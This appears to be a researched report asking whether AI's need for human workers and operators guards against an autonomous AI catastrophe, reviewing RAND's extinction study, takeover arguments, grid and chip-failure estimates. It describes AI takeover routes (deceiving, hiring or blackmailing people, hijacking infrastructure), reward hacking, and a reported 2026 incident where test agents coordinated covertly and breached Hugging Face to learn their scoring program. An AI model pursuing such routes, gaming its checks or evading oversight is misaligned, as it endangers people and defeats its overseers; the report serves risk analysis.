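# Does the need for people to build and run dangerous technologies protect against an autonomous AI catastrophe?

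## The argument that AI cannot do great harm without people

A human dependency is a step in building, maintaining or using a technology that machines cannot currently carry out without people. AI systems have many such dependencies, since people make the chips, repair the power lines that supply them, handle the samples in biology laboratories and hold the authority to fire weapons. Some writers conclude that these dependencies protect against an autonomous AI catastrophe, meaning mass harm that an AI causes on its own initiative and not on a person's orders. They argue that an AI with harmful aims would fail because it would need help from the people it was going to harm. Others answer that an AI could hire, deceive or threaten those people, or eventually replace them with robots, and that some disasters require no helpers.

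### AI agents and their goals

An AI agent is a program that takes many steps towards a goal with little or no supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, software that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. The agent uses the model to write code, search the web, send messages and operate other programs. The model is a very large file of numbers that can do nothing until it runs on specialised chips. These chips are kept in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings that consume electricity, need cooling and wear out. No single data centre is essential, though. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to the other servers within its reach.

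Developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, rather than by writing its goals in directly. The system ends up with whatever tendencies earned good scores, and these can differ from what the developers intended. A programming agent that scores well when its code passes automatic checks may learn to satisfy the checks, whether or not the program works. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states, as part of the case it goes on to criticise, that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect trained systems to end up with other goals.

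*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that extra resources and continued operation help with a wide range of tasks, so a system may pursue them without malice, as means to an ordinary end. The paper adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, uses the term "potentially rogue AI" for an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The argument that AI cannot do great harm without people concerns a separate question, which is whether such a system could act on its aims.

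### Construction, upkeep and deployment

People are necessary for construction, upkeep and deployment. Construction means making the dangerous thing and its parts, such as the chips in a data centre, the robots in an army or the virus in a flask. Upkeep means keeping an AI and its machines running. In a 2023 essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee listed some of this work: fixing overhead power lines and underground fibre-optic cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. He wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity for such jobs. Deployment means putting a finished capability to use, as when an officer launches a missile or a manager connects an AI to the controls of a power grid.

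The effect of a refusal depends on who refuses. If the builders refuse, the weapon never exists. If the repair crews refuse, a running system keeps running until something breaks, which may be long after it has done its harm. If the people in charge of a weapon refuse to use it, the weapon still exists and could be used later.

Some of this work is hard to hand over even to another person because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and apprenticeship and which written instructions do not convey. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee about when machines could take over the remaining human work, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He suggests that the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan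 each know very specific things, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

### The premises

The case for relying on these people has three premises.

1. Every route to catastrophe passes through a step that only people can do.
2. The people at that step will notice what they are part of, and will refuse.
3. The step will stay human for long enough.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. The claim about routes is the easiest to refute, because a single route that bypasses people is enough. Researchers at RAND, a Californian think tank, have examined this claim for human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a safeguard that blocks an essential step can lower the risk from that pathway, but that an analyst must still examine the alternatives before drawing any conclusion about the total risk.

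Whether people would notice and refuse varies from case to case, because workers in a chip factory and officers in a missile silo know very different things about what their work is for. How long the step will still need people is a forecast, and whether that is "long enough" depends on what has to happen in the meantime. Ten years of protection would be very valuable if researchers could use them to learn how to give AI systems reliable goals, but would otherwise only delay the danger.

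### Lee's case against fearing a takeover

Lee's 2023 essay states the argument most clearly. He argued against the "fast takeoff" scenario, in which AI abilities climb so quickly that a system overpowers humanity before anyone can respond. He granted that intelligence helps with conquest, but wrote that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start out controlling none of them.

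Readers of the essay challenged Lee with a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had imagined AI systems developing enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee replied in Understanding AI with a thought experiment in which an AI has a trillion dollars and virtual labour equal to a million workers. To build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, he argued, the AI would need a permit, and local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also need a big workforce with the right skills, and some recruits would work out that they were building killer robots and tell the government. A remote Pacific island would first need ports and airports, which might take years to build, and the United States would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but not the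 heavy equipment a global war requires. Lee conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not, but he expected governments to notice and stop any such project long before it threatened the world.

In this account, an AI with money can get people to work for it, but it cannot get enough of them for such a conspicuous project without someone talking. Lee had already argued along these lines in a 2014 article for Vox, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises. He wrote that a plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at enlisting them for an evil plot. He also argued that doing without people would require robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines, and that these robots would be fantastically complex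 and need still more robots to service them.

The protection depends largely on how many people must knowingly take part. Thousands of informed recruits would each have a chance to expose a plan, but there is far less protection against a plan that needs only one person, or thousands who do not know what they are doing. In a comment on the essay, one reader suggested that an AI in control of an Amazon warehouse could send any goods anywhere, because the staff already pick and pack items as a machine directs. Another pointed out that he could earn money in a remote job and pay people to act in cities he would never visit. An AI could do the same, he said, or break into someone's email and use what it found for blackmail.

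Lee also did not treat the protection as permanent. A reader who disagreed with him described the essay's policy proposal as keeping people in control of the physical world, and objected that the lost productivity would cost more than giving AI systems the right goals. If that is the proposal, governments would have to preserve AI's current dependence on people through regulation, much as they guard and count the material for nuclear weapons.

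### Yudkowsky's opposing picture

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, holds nearly the opposite view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with any moderately wide channel to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". He writes that losing a conflict with such a system looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

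Yudkowsky illustrates this with nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules. In his scenario, an AI gains access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike at a set time. He offers this scenario as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do, so a flaw in its details would not by itself change his conclusion.

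In Yudkowsky's story, a company makes the proteins and a helper mixes them, so he accepts that an AI would need humans at first. He denies that those humans would understand what they were doing, or that the AI would still need them after the first successful batch. The AI's plan uses one ignorant helper and no visible factory, so it avoids the permits and suspicious recruits that Lee describes.

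The proteins are the weak point, because nobody has built machinery of this kind and Yudkowsky relies on theoretical analyses of what physics allows. Some history does support him. He recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard less of this after DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold 2 made great progress on the problem. He also cites AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaZero could play millions of games without a physical board. A designer of molecular machines might have to find out by experiment what works, and experiments take time, equipment and, for now, people. Lee stressed in his 2014 article that most of the information needed to solve hard problems is not written down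 anywhere. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how far thought can replace trial and error.

### Extinction, takeover and lesser disasters

AI Impacts raises another objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone dies in the same second. Both sides can lose a conflict, so defeating humanity would not be enough for an AI to win. If everyone dropped dead in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too.

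The argument's strength depends on whether the disaster is extinction, meaning the death of every human being, or takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human societies whether or not people survive. An AI that took over could keep people alive to run the power stations, so needing them would give it a reason not to kill them but wouldn't stop it from ruling them. For an AI that wants to go on existing, killing everyone makes sense only once it is what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient, meaning that with its machines and industry it can maintain and copy itself indefinitely with no humans left. The claim that an AI would spare people while it needs them also assumes that it cares about its own future and judges its needs correctly. A system that had a short-term goal or misjudged its needs might destroy what it depends on.

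Lesser disasters, in which many people die but humanity recovers, require less of an AI, because it does not need to survive or control anything afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that predictions of extinction carry a heavier burden of proof. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive or adapt, and evidence that an AI could cause severe disruption does not explain this. They also distinguish two other permanent outcomes: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover although people remain alive, and the loss of human influence over civilisation's course. The loss of influence could happen gradually, as people delegate one decision after another, without any single act that someone could have refused.

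### Five tests for a human dependency

Even if an AI needs people to cause great harm, that need can give little protection. This report uses five tests of its own, listed below, to assess how much protection such a dependency gives.

1. No substitute exists. Neither a machine nor another method can do what the person does.
2. The people know what they are contributing to.
3. They are free to refuse, without threats or pressure that most people would give in to.
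4. One refusal stops the plan, either because nobody else can do the work or because the person who refuses also raises the alarm.
5. The need lasts for as long as the danger does.

A dependency that fails one of these may still slow a plan or make it more expensive, but it cannot be relied on to stop the plan.

According to Lee, there was no good robotic substitute in 2023 for the technicians who replace broken servers in data centres. But a technician sees a fault report and a rack number, and the job looks the same whatever the software on the server is doing. A technician can resign, but that changes little, because the employer hires someone else and the model runs in other buildings too. Refusal would have a real effect only if technicians in general took part, and they would all have to learn of the danger and agree about it. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the job will need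 a human.

A missile officer at least knows that the weapon is a nuclear missile, although a false report of an enemy attack could mislead the officer about the reason for launching it. It is less clear that the officer is free to refuse, because military discipline exists to make people carry out orders. Under a two-person rule, which forbids anyone to act alone on a weapon, either officer can block their own crew's launch but not another crew's. A machine could also turn the key, so the officer is needed only as long as the government requires a person to do it.

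## Which catastrophes need human help and which do not

Whether an AI would need human help to cause a catastrophe depends on the catastrophe. Extinction would require the most of an AI. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND, May 2025) examines what an AI would have to be able to do to kill every person on Earth.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains its origins in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He was a sceptic, more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasters had often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but his team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that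 humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

The team then looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor rule out would not be a counterexample.

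For nuclear war, they supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states. They judged that some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by soot that blocks sunlight). Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would send up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

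This finding depends on the size of the arsenal and on where people live. It would hold even if every missile officer obeyed the AI, so it is not evidence that human refusal protects anyone. The report also considers how an AI might cause a nuclear launch. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, a government might build AI into its chain of decision, or an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or falsified sensor data, or gain unauthorised control through computer networks. People with launch authority could block some of these routes, but the report's conclusion about extinction does not depend on their doing so.

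### The arithmetic of a pandemic

Vermeer's pandemic example is a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people and still leaves more than 800,000 alive. If N is the number of people in the world, a the share who catch the disease and L the share of those infected who die, the number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − a × L).

If a disease infected all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive and its lethality (L) were 0.9999, one person in 10,000 would survive, or about 820,000 people. Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease that infected everyone would have to kill all but about one person in two million, a lethality of roughly 99.99995 per cent.

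The number of people the disease reaches matters even more. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million alive. The RAND team reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way.

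The survivor count is less reassuring than it looks, however. One survivor in 10,000 means about 100 people in a city of a million, many of them strangers to each other, without running water or a food supply. A few thousand people together on a remote island would be more likely to recover than the same number scattered across a continent. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the RAND researchers say that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived. They also considered combined attacks, in which a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes followed on the remaining population centres.

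They could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. This does not refute the hypothesis, but it falls far short of showing that humanity would survive.

### A few hundred megatons of gas

The team's strongest counterexample was climate change. They decided that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not wipe out humanity, since people would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases would make the whole Earth too hot to live on, and that this is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

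An AI would have to get this gas made without anyone stopping it. If it needed 300 megatons over ten years, the plants would have to make about 82,000 tonnes a day and then store or release it. Timothy B. Lee thought this kind of conspicuous project would be impossible to hide. But a worker at one plant might see only an ordinary industrial chemical and have no reason to refuse to make it. The total output of all the plants, or the gas itself in the atmosphere, would reveal the project, so protection would come mainly from the inspectors and scientists who monitor them.

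The RAND report called this scenario a true extinction threat that might falsify its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. Across all three scenarios, the report concluded that extinction was not plausible unless some actor deliberately sought it, and that such an actor would still face significant constraints.

Vermeer's view seems to have hardened since. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as saying that predictions of extinction by AI are better understood as "prophecies", because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. His objection fairly applies to anyone who claims to know that the chance is 10 per cent, but also to confident reassurance, since nobody can test how an AI far more capable than today's would go about killing people.

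### The four capabilities

The RAND team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all of these:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to work through key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery controlled by software, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the means to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help, and to escape notice.

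AI depends on infrastructure that people maintain, and the report says this infrastructure would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. That would happen before extinction was complete, since someone or something would still have to find the isolated communities. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker whose whole case against extinction is that superintelligence will arrive before machines can sustain themselves, so an AI that brought down civilisation would stop running while some humans lived on.

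An AI would need to persuade or deceive people only because they control steps it cannot carry out itself, or could stop it if they noticed what it was doing. With capable enough robots, it would need to win over fewer people, but it would still have to avoid detection by the rest.

Control of machinery is a mixed case. If a computer already controls a plant, an AI that breaks into that computer may need nobody's cooperation. Handling a virus or building a new plant requires a person, or a robot that can do the work. The Los Angeles Times column says that RAND's three threats all require human action, but the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, makes a weaker claim. It says that in the pathogen scenario an AI would need human assistance unless generally capable robots became available.

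The objective of causing extinction could come from a person or from training that went wrong, so it does not depend on human help. An AI could also cause extinction while pursuing some other goal. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes the old thought experiment of a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns all matter on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Vermeer argues that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for a secret stockpile of greenhouse gas, because hiding it takes deliberate effort. It is less convincing for an AI that already runs its own mines and factories and has no need to hide what they do to the climate.

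An AI would need all four capabilities on RAND's list to cause extinction, so removing any one of them should prevent it. But Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He adds that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have observed some that can scheme and deceive.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published a response, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects first to the choice of scenarios, arguing that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and that they were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

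The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control before killing everyone. It argues that those who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, gave up resistance as pointless. By the Observatory's calculation, about 0.01 per cent of the population had to die for the country to lose control of its affairs. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength and disabling enough of its opponents' ability to resist. It could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time. A commenter defending this argument under the post wrote that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan, and could order one part of the population to kill another.

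This answers much of RAND's argument. Vermeer's team considered who would survive a sudden attack, and found that the AI would struggle to reach people who had fled or isolated themselves. An AI that already governed the survivors could take its time finding them, and would have much less need for secrecy. It could also keep its human maintainers alive and working while it built machines to replace them, so it would not have to become self-sufficient before it attacked. It would still have to meet RAND's requirement of eventually doing without people, but with no deadline.

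The Observatory's argument is much weaker on how the AI gets control to begin with. The Rotterdam figure covers only the dead on the losing side, not the people the winning side needed. The bombing was persuasive because a German army had already invaded, and Germany then needed soldiers, police and administrators to run the occupation. An AI would need human collaborators or a great many robots to do these jobs. The Observatory says that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to hire people, and could manipulate public opinion through the media until nobody resisted. It admits that all of this is speculative. Another commenter complained that the post never describes a strategy that would work and that it changes the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone.

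The complaint about goalposts describes RAND's study correctly, but it does not justify the conclusion that extinction is very hard to cause. If takeover is feasible, extinction may only be a matter of time. The Observatory has shown that the obstacles RAND identified would not protect people after a takeover. RAND's study did not set out to examine the separate question of whether an AI's dependence on people could prevent the takeover itself.

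### Four outcomes and the help they require

How much human help an AI needs depends greatly on what it does. The table compares extinction with three outcomes that leave many people alive. The comparison is based on today's robots, which cannot replace most human workers.

| Outcome | Help needed to bring it about | Help needed afterwards | What refusal could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Physical work on weapons, pathogens or chemicals | Maintenance of the AI while it hunts down survivors, with fewer and fewer people left to do it | Could stop the plan at several stages |
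| Takeover with people alive and working | Control of governments, security forces or essential services | Continuing work and obedience from large numbers of people | Could undo the takeover, if enough people acted together |
| Mass-casualty attack | A limited amount of laboratory work, or a decision to use a weapon | None | Could stop the attack only before it happens |
| Disabling infrastructure by software | None, if the machinery is already connected and vulnerable | None | Little, because nobody has to be asked |

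The protection is strongest against extinction because causing it takes so many steps, any of which could fail, and the last steps come when the workforce is dying. Even an AI that had deceived all its helpers about what they were doing would lose them as the plan began to succeed. This last safeguard does not depend on anyone's courage or judgement, because the technicians needed to repair a power station, for example, would be dead.

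A takeover does not destroy the AI's workforce in this way. The people who run the power stations would still be there and could, in theory, shut the AI down by walking out. In practice, they would have to do it together, at the risk of punishment, and might depend on the same power stations for their own heat and water. They might not even want to walk out if people had handed over control gradually and willingly.

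A mass-casualty attack requires even less human help. Someone may have to do difficult laboratory work, or an officer may have to authorise a launch, and either can be a serious obstacle. But the AI needs this help only once, perhaps from only a few people, and if one group refuses, the AI can try another. Safeguards have to stop the attack before the release or launch, because refusing to help afterwards cannot reverse the deaths.

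Software attacks on infrastructure need the least human help because people have already built the physical equipment and connected it to networks. An attacker who gets into the controls can use the existing pumps and switches. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that critical failures in advanced AI could spread disruption across essential services as AI becomes more embedded in them. Human help matters mainly for recovery. Engineers must find the fault, repair the damage and restart the system, and they have strong reasons to try.

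The boundary between the last two outcomes is blurred. A city can manage for a few hours without electricity, but a long failure of power, water and hospitals would kill people in large numbers. A software attack that started without human help could therefore end as a mass-casualty event. The number of deaths would depend on how quickly people could restore these services.

### The Hugging Face breach

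In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person asking them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

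The agents did this without recruiting a Hugging Face employee or hiring anyone to handle equipment. The attack didn't need all of the agents either, since about 500 took no part. The people in charge were also slow to learn what had happened. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on July 16.

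A Los Angeles Times columnist disputes that these agents went rogue. He points out that OpenAI deliberately turned off guardrails that would have prevented the hack, to see what would happen, and argues that everything an AI does results at some level from human activity. He quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who blames the people who failed to set up safe testing conditions. They are right that people made the breach possible and could have prevented it. But human responsibility for an accident doesn't protect against it the way a need for human help does. The attack on Hugging Face could go ahead without approval from anyone at OpenAI, so nobody there had the chance to refuse.

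The breach was still very far from a catastrophe. The agents got into a company's computers and took data, but they did not disable a power grid or injure anyone. They were also running on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could act against them once it knew. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The breach is evidence of some ability to get into real systems and get around restrictions. It provides little evidence about whether agents could keep what they had taken while a company or government was actively trying to remove them.

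### RAND's crisis exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a much worse attack of the same general kind. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants across the four sessions, 17 of them current or former US government officials, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Each session lasted two hours and was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with vulnerabilities much like today's.

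In the first half, a cyberattack struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occurred around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

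The players' first difficulty was deciding who had attacked them. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They could not easily do both. An AI's dependence on people is a useful safeguard only if those people know what they are dealing with, and here the government might have spent the first week preparing to fight China when it needed China's help.

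Shutting the machines down was no simpler. In every session the players wanted to switch off infected systems, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. The government would need to know which systems were in use and work with the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested that off switches would have to be physically built into machines, in case the AI had compromised the software. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one session, players warned that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications too, so they might struggle to coordinate any of this.

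The exercise's designers wrote the attack's success into the scenario and asked the players to respond, so the exercise doesn't show that AI agents could carry out such an attack. It does suggest that people's dependence on machines can favour the attacker. The players worried about the wider harm their emergency measures would do, because the machines they wanted to unplug also supplied people with water and power. An AI that had taken over those systems would not need people's continued help if they were unwilling to turn the systems off.

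The scenario relied on robots and vehicles that people had already bought and put to work. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but says existing safety practices for such machines could reduce the danger if owners applied them properly. An AI that hacks a networked robot can use it for physical work, such as opening a valve or carrying a package, that it would otherwise need a person to do. The players in the exercise wanted people to keep doing some of that work, and asked for manual backups that could keep essential services running after the computers were switched off.

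## What keeps an AI running, and the people it takes

A large AI also needs people to supply its electricity, maintain its cooling, repair its computers and make new chips. If those people vanished, the electricity would fail first, within about a day in most places. The chips could keep working for years if they had another source of power, and the loss of the factories and mines needed to make new ones would matter last.

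### Electricity

Power stations have automatic controls, but many still need an operator within hours. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, a reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope asked how long the electricity would last if zombies overran North America. Una answered seriously, drawing on months spent in power station control rooms.

At most coal power stations, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers holding roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply. An operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una thought that many unattended coal stations would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Some gas-fired stations need much less attention, and Una had worked at one that ran almost by itself for three days at a time. But their gas comes through pipelines, and the experts Una asked expected most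 pipelines to hold their pressure for only one to three days without people. A nuclear station might run for a few days to a week. A hydroelectric station could last for days or weeks, since it runs on the water behind the dam.

The grid that connects these stations would fail before the longest-running of them. When one station drops out, the voltage falls elsewhere, and automatic protection disconnects more of the network. In August 2003 a chain of these failures shut down more than 265 North American power stations within a few hours, despite people's efforts to contain it. Operators isolated a large area in western New York that still had power, and engineers used it to restart the rest days later. Without people to do this, Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours and darkness across most of the United States and Canada within 24. After a week, only a few abandoned sites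 would still have electricity.

These are an engineer's guesses from a time when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal's share has since fallen sharply, but gas has replaced much of it, and gas-fired power plants need those pipelines. Solar panels need no fuel, but many installations shut off automatically when the grid goes down.

A data centre has backup generators, but they need people too. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) puts the failure rate of diesel generators at places like hospitals and military bases at 40 per cent, and says most would last no more than a day or two without someone to refill the tanks and check the oil. The same article says that a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years with the right equipment.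 An AI with a supply like that would not need the national grid to keep running.

Preparation would also help. Una thought that, with some warning, operators could split the grid into islands, cut off the least important areas and ignore the less important alarms. Coal stations had 45 to 60 days of fuel and could stretch it to six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year before refuelling. An AI controlling the grid could do some of this through software, and it would have far less demand to meet if nobody was alive to use the power, but it would still need something to drive the bulldozers.

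### Cooling and repairs

If the electricity failed, the cooling would fail too. Nearly all the power that a chip uses turns into heat, which fans and pumps have to carry away. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in large AI systems. According to TweakTown, an H100 uses around 700 watts, so Meta's chips could together produce about 11 megawatts of heat. A chip that gets too hot slows down and then switches itself off. Even with the power on, a leak or a broken pump could stop part of a data centre, and someone would have to fix it.

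Most failures in the computers themselves are less urgent. During 54 days of Meta's training run, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred, about one every three hours, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. According to TweakTown, only three of the 419 interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

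Training is especially fragile because thousands of chips work in step, and one failure can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. An AI that only needed to keep running could spread its copies across separate groups of machines. A failure would then stop only one copy.

If a share r of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

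(1 − r)^t.

Meta's GPU and memory faults come to about 9 per cent of its chips a year, and TrendForce reports the same figure. At that rate, 62 per cent of the chips would still work after five years (0.91⁵), half after a little over seven years, and a tenth after 24.

However, the 9 per cent is a count of interruptions, and some of those chips may have worked again after a restart. The rate depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or about 17.5 per cent a year, which matches Meta's total for interruptions of every kind. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) separates broken parts from temporary faults. Its researchers ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, an older GPU, for a year and recorded 58 incidents. The machines recovered in 50 of them, typically after a restart. The other eight required new parts: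 five central processors, two network cards and one GPU.

Hardware in other clusters has failed much more often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on IBM's AI machines, and the supplier had to repair many of these failures.

Estimates of how often GPUs fail differ widely even for the same computer. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average of 2.8 years before a Titan GPU failed to derive a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the records of 19,319 of these GPUs over nearly seven years and counts 4,220 failures of two serious kinds, which is about 22 per cent of the chips. The most likely explanation is that the 2.8-year average excludes the majority of GPUs, which did not fail.

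The table applies the formula to these rates, as if every failure were permanent and the rate never changed.

| Machines | Failures per year | Share left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand V100s, GPUs only (*DumpsterCluster*) | 0.8% | 96% |
| Titan, from the count in *SSH-Net* | At least 3.5% | At most 84% |
| Second-hand V100s, all replaced parts (*DumpsterCluster*) | 6.25% | 72% |
| Meta's H100s, GPU and memory faults (DatacenterDynamics) | 9% | 62% |
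| Titan, from the average in *GATE* | 30% | 17% |
| IBM's machines (*ReviveMoE*) | 2–5% a month | 5–30% |

Even at the worst of these rates, more than 99 per cent of the chips would still work at the end of the first day, when most of the grid would be without power.

The uncertainty is much greater over several years, because old equipment may fail faster. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a Google fleet in which disk drives failed at 1.7 per cent a year when new and at more than 8.6 per cent in their third year. Spare machines would make up for some of the losses. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates, from two and a half years of error records from the AI supercomputer Delta, that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. At Meta's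 failure rate, a 20 per cent reserve would last about two years without repairs.

### Replacement chips

A data centre that could get no new chips would lose capacity slowly, so closing a chip factory would take years to have much effect. The factory would also be the hardest part of the supply chain to restore. AI Impacts gives GPUs a working life of about five to seven years and points out that only a few firms can do each step of making new ones. These firms are spread around the world, and other organisations have struggled to copy their tacit knowledge. The factories also rely on suppliers of very pure silicon and water, and those suppliers rely on mines and transport. Stocks of materials and finished chips would delay the effects of losing a mine, but an AI that meant to last indefinitely would eventually have to reopen it.

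### The argument that killing everyone is suicide

This chain is the basis for AI Impacts' claim that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its post considers four objections.

One objection is that the AI could work out how to do everything for itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that the AI could not be confident of success without trying. The AI's plan for running a chip factory might contain a mistake that showed up only in production, when nobody was left to help. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce this risk but not remove it, because people find skilled trades hard to learn even with such hands.

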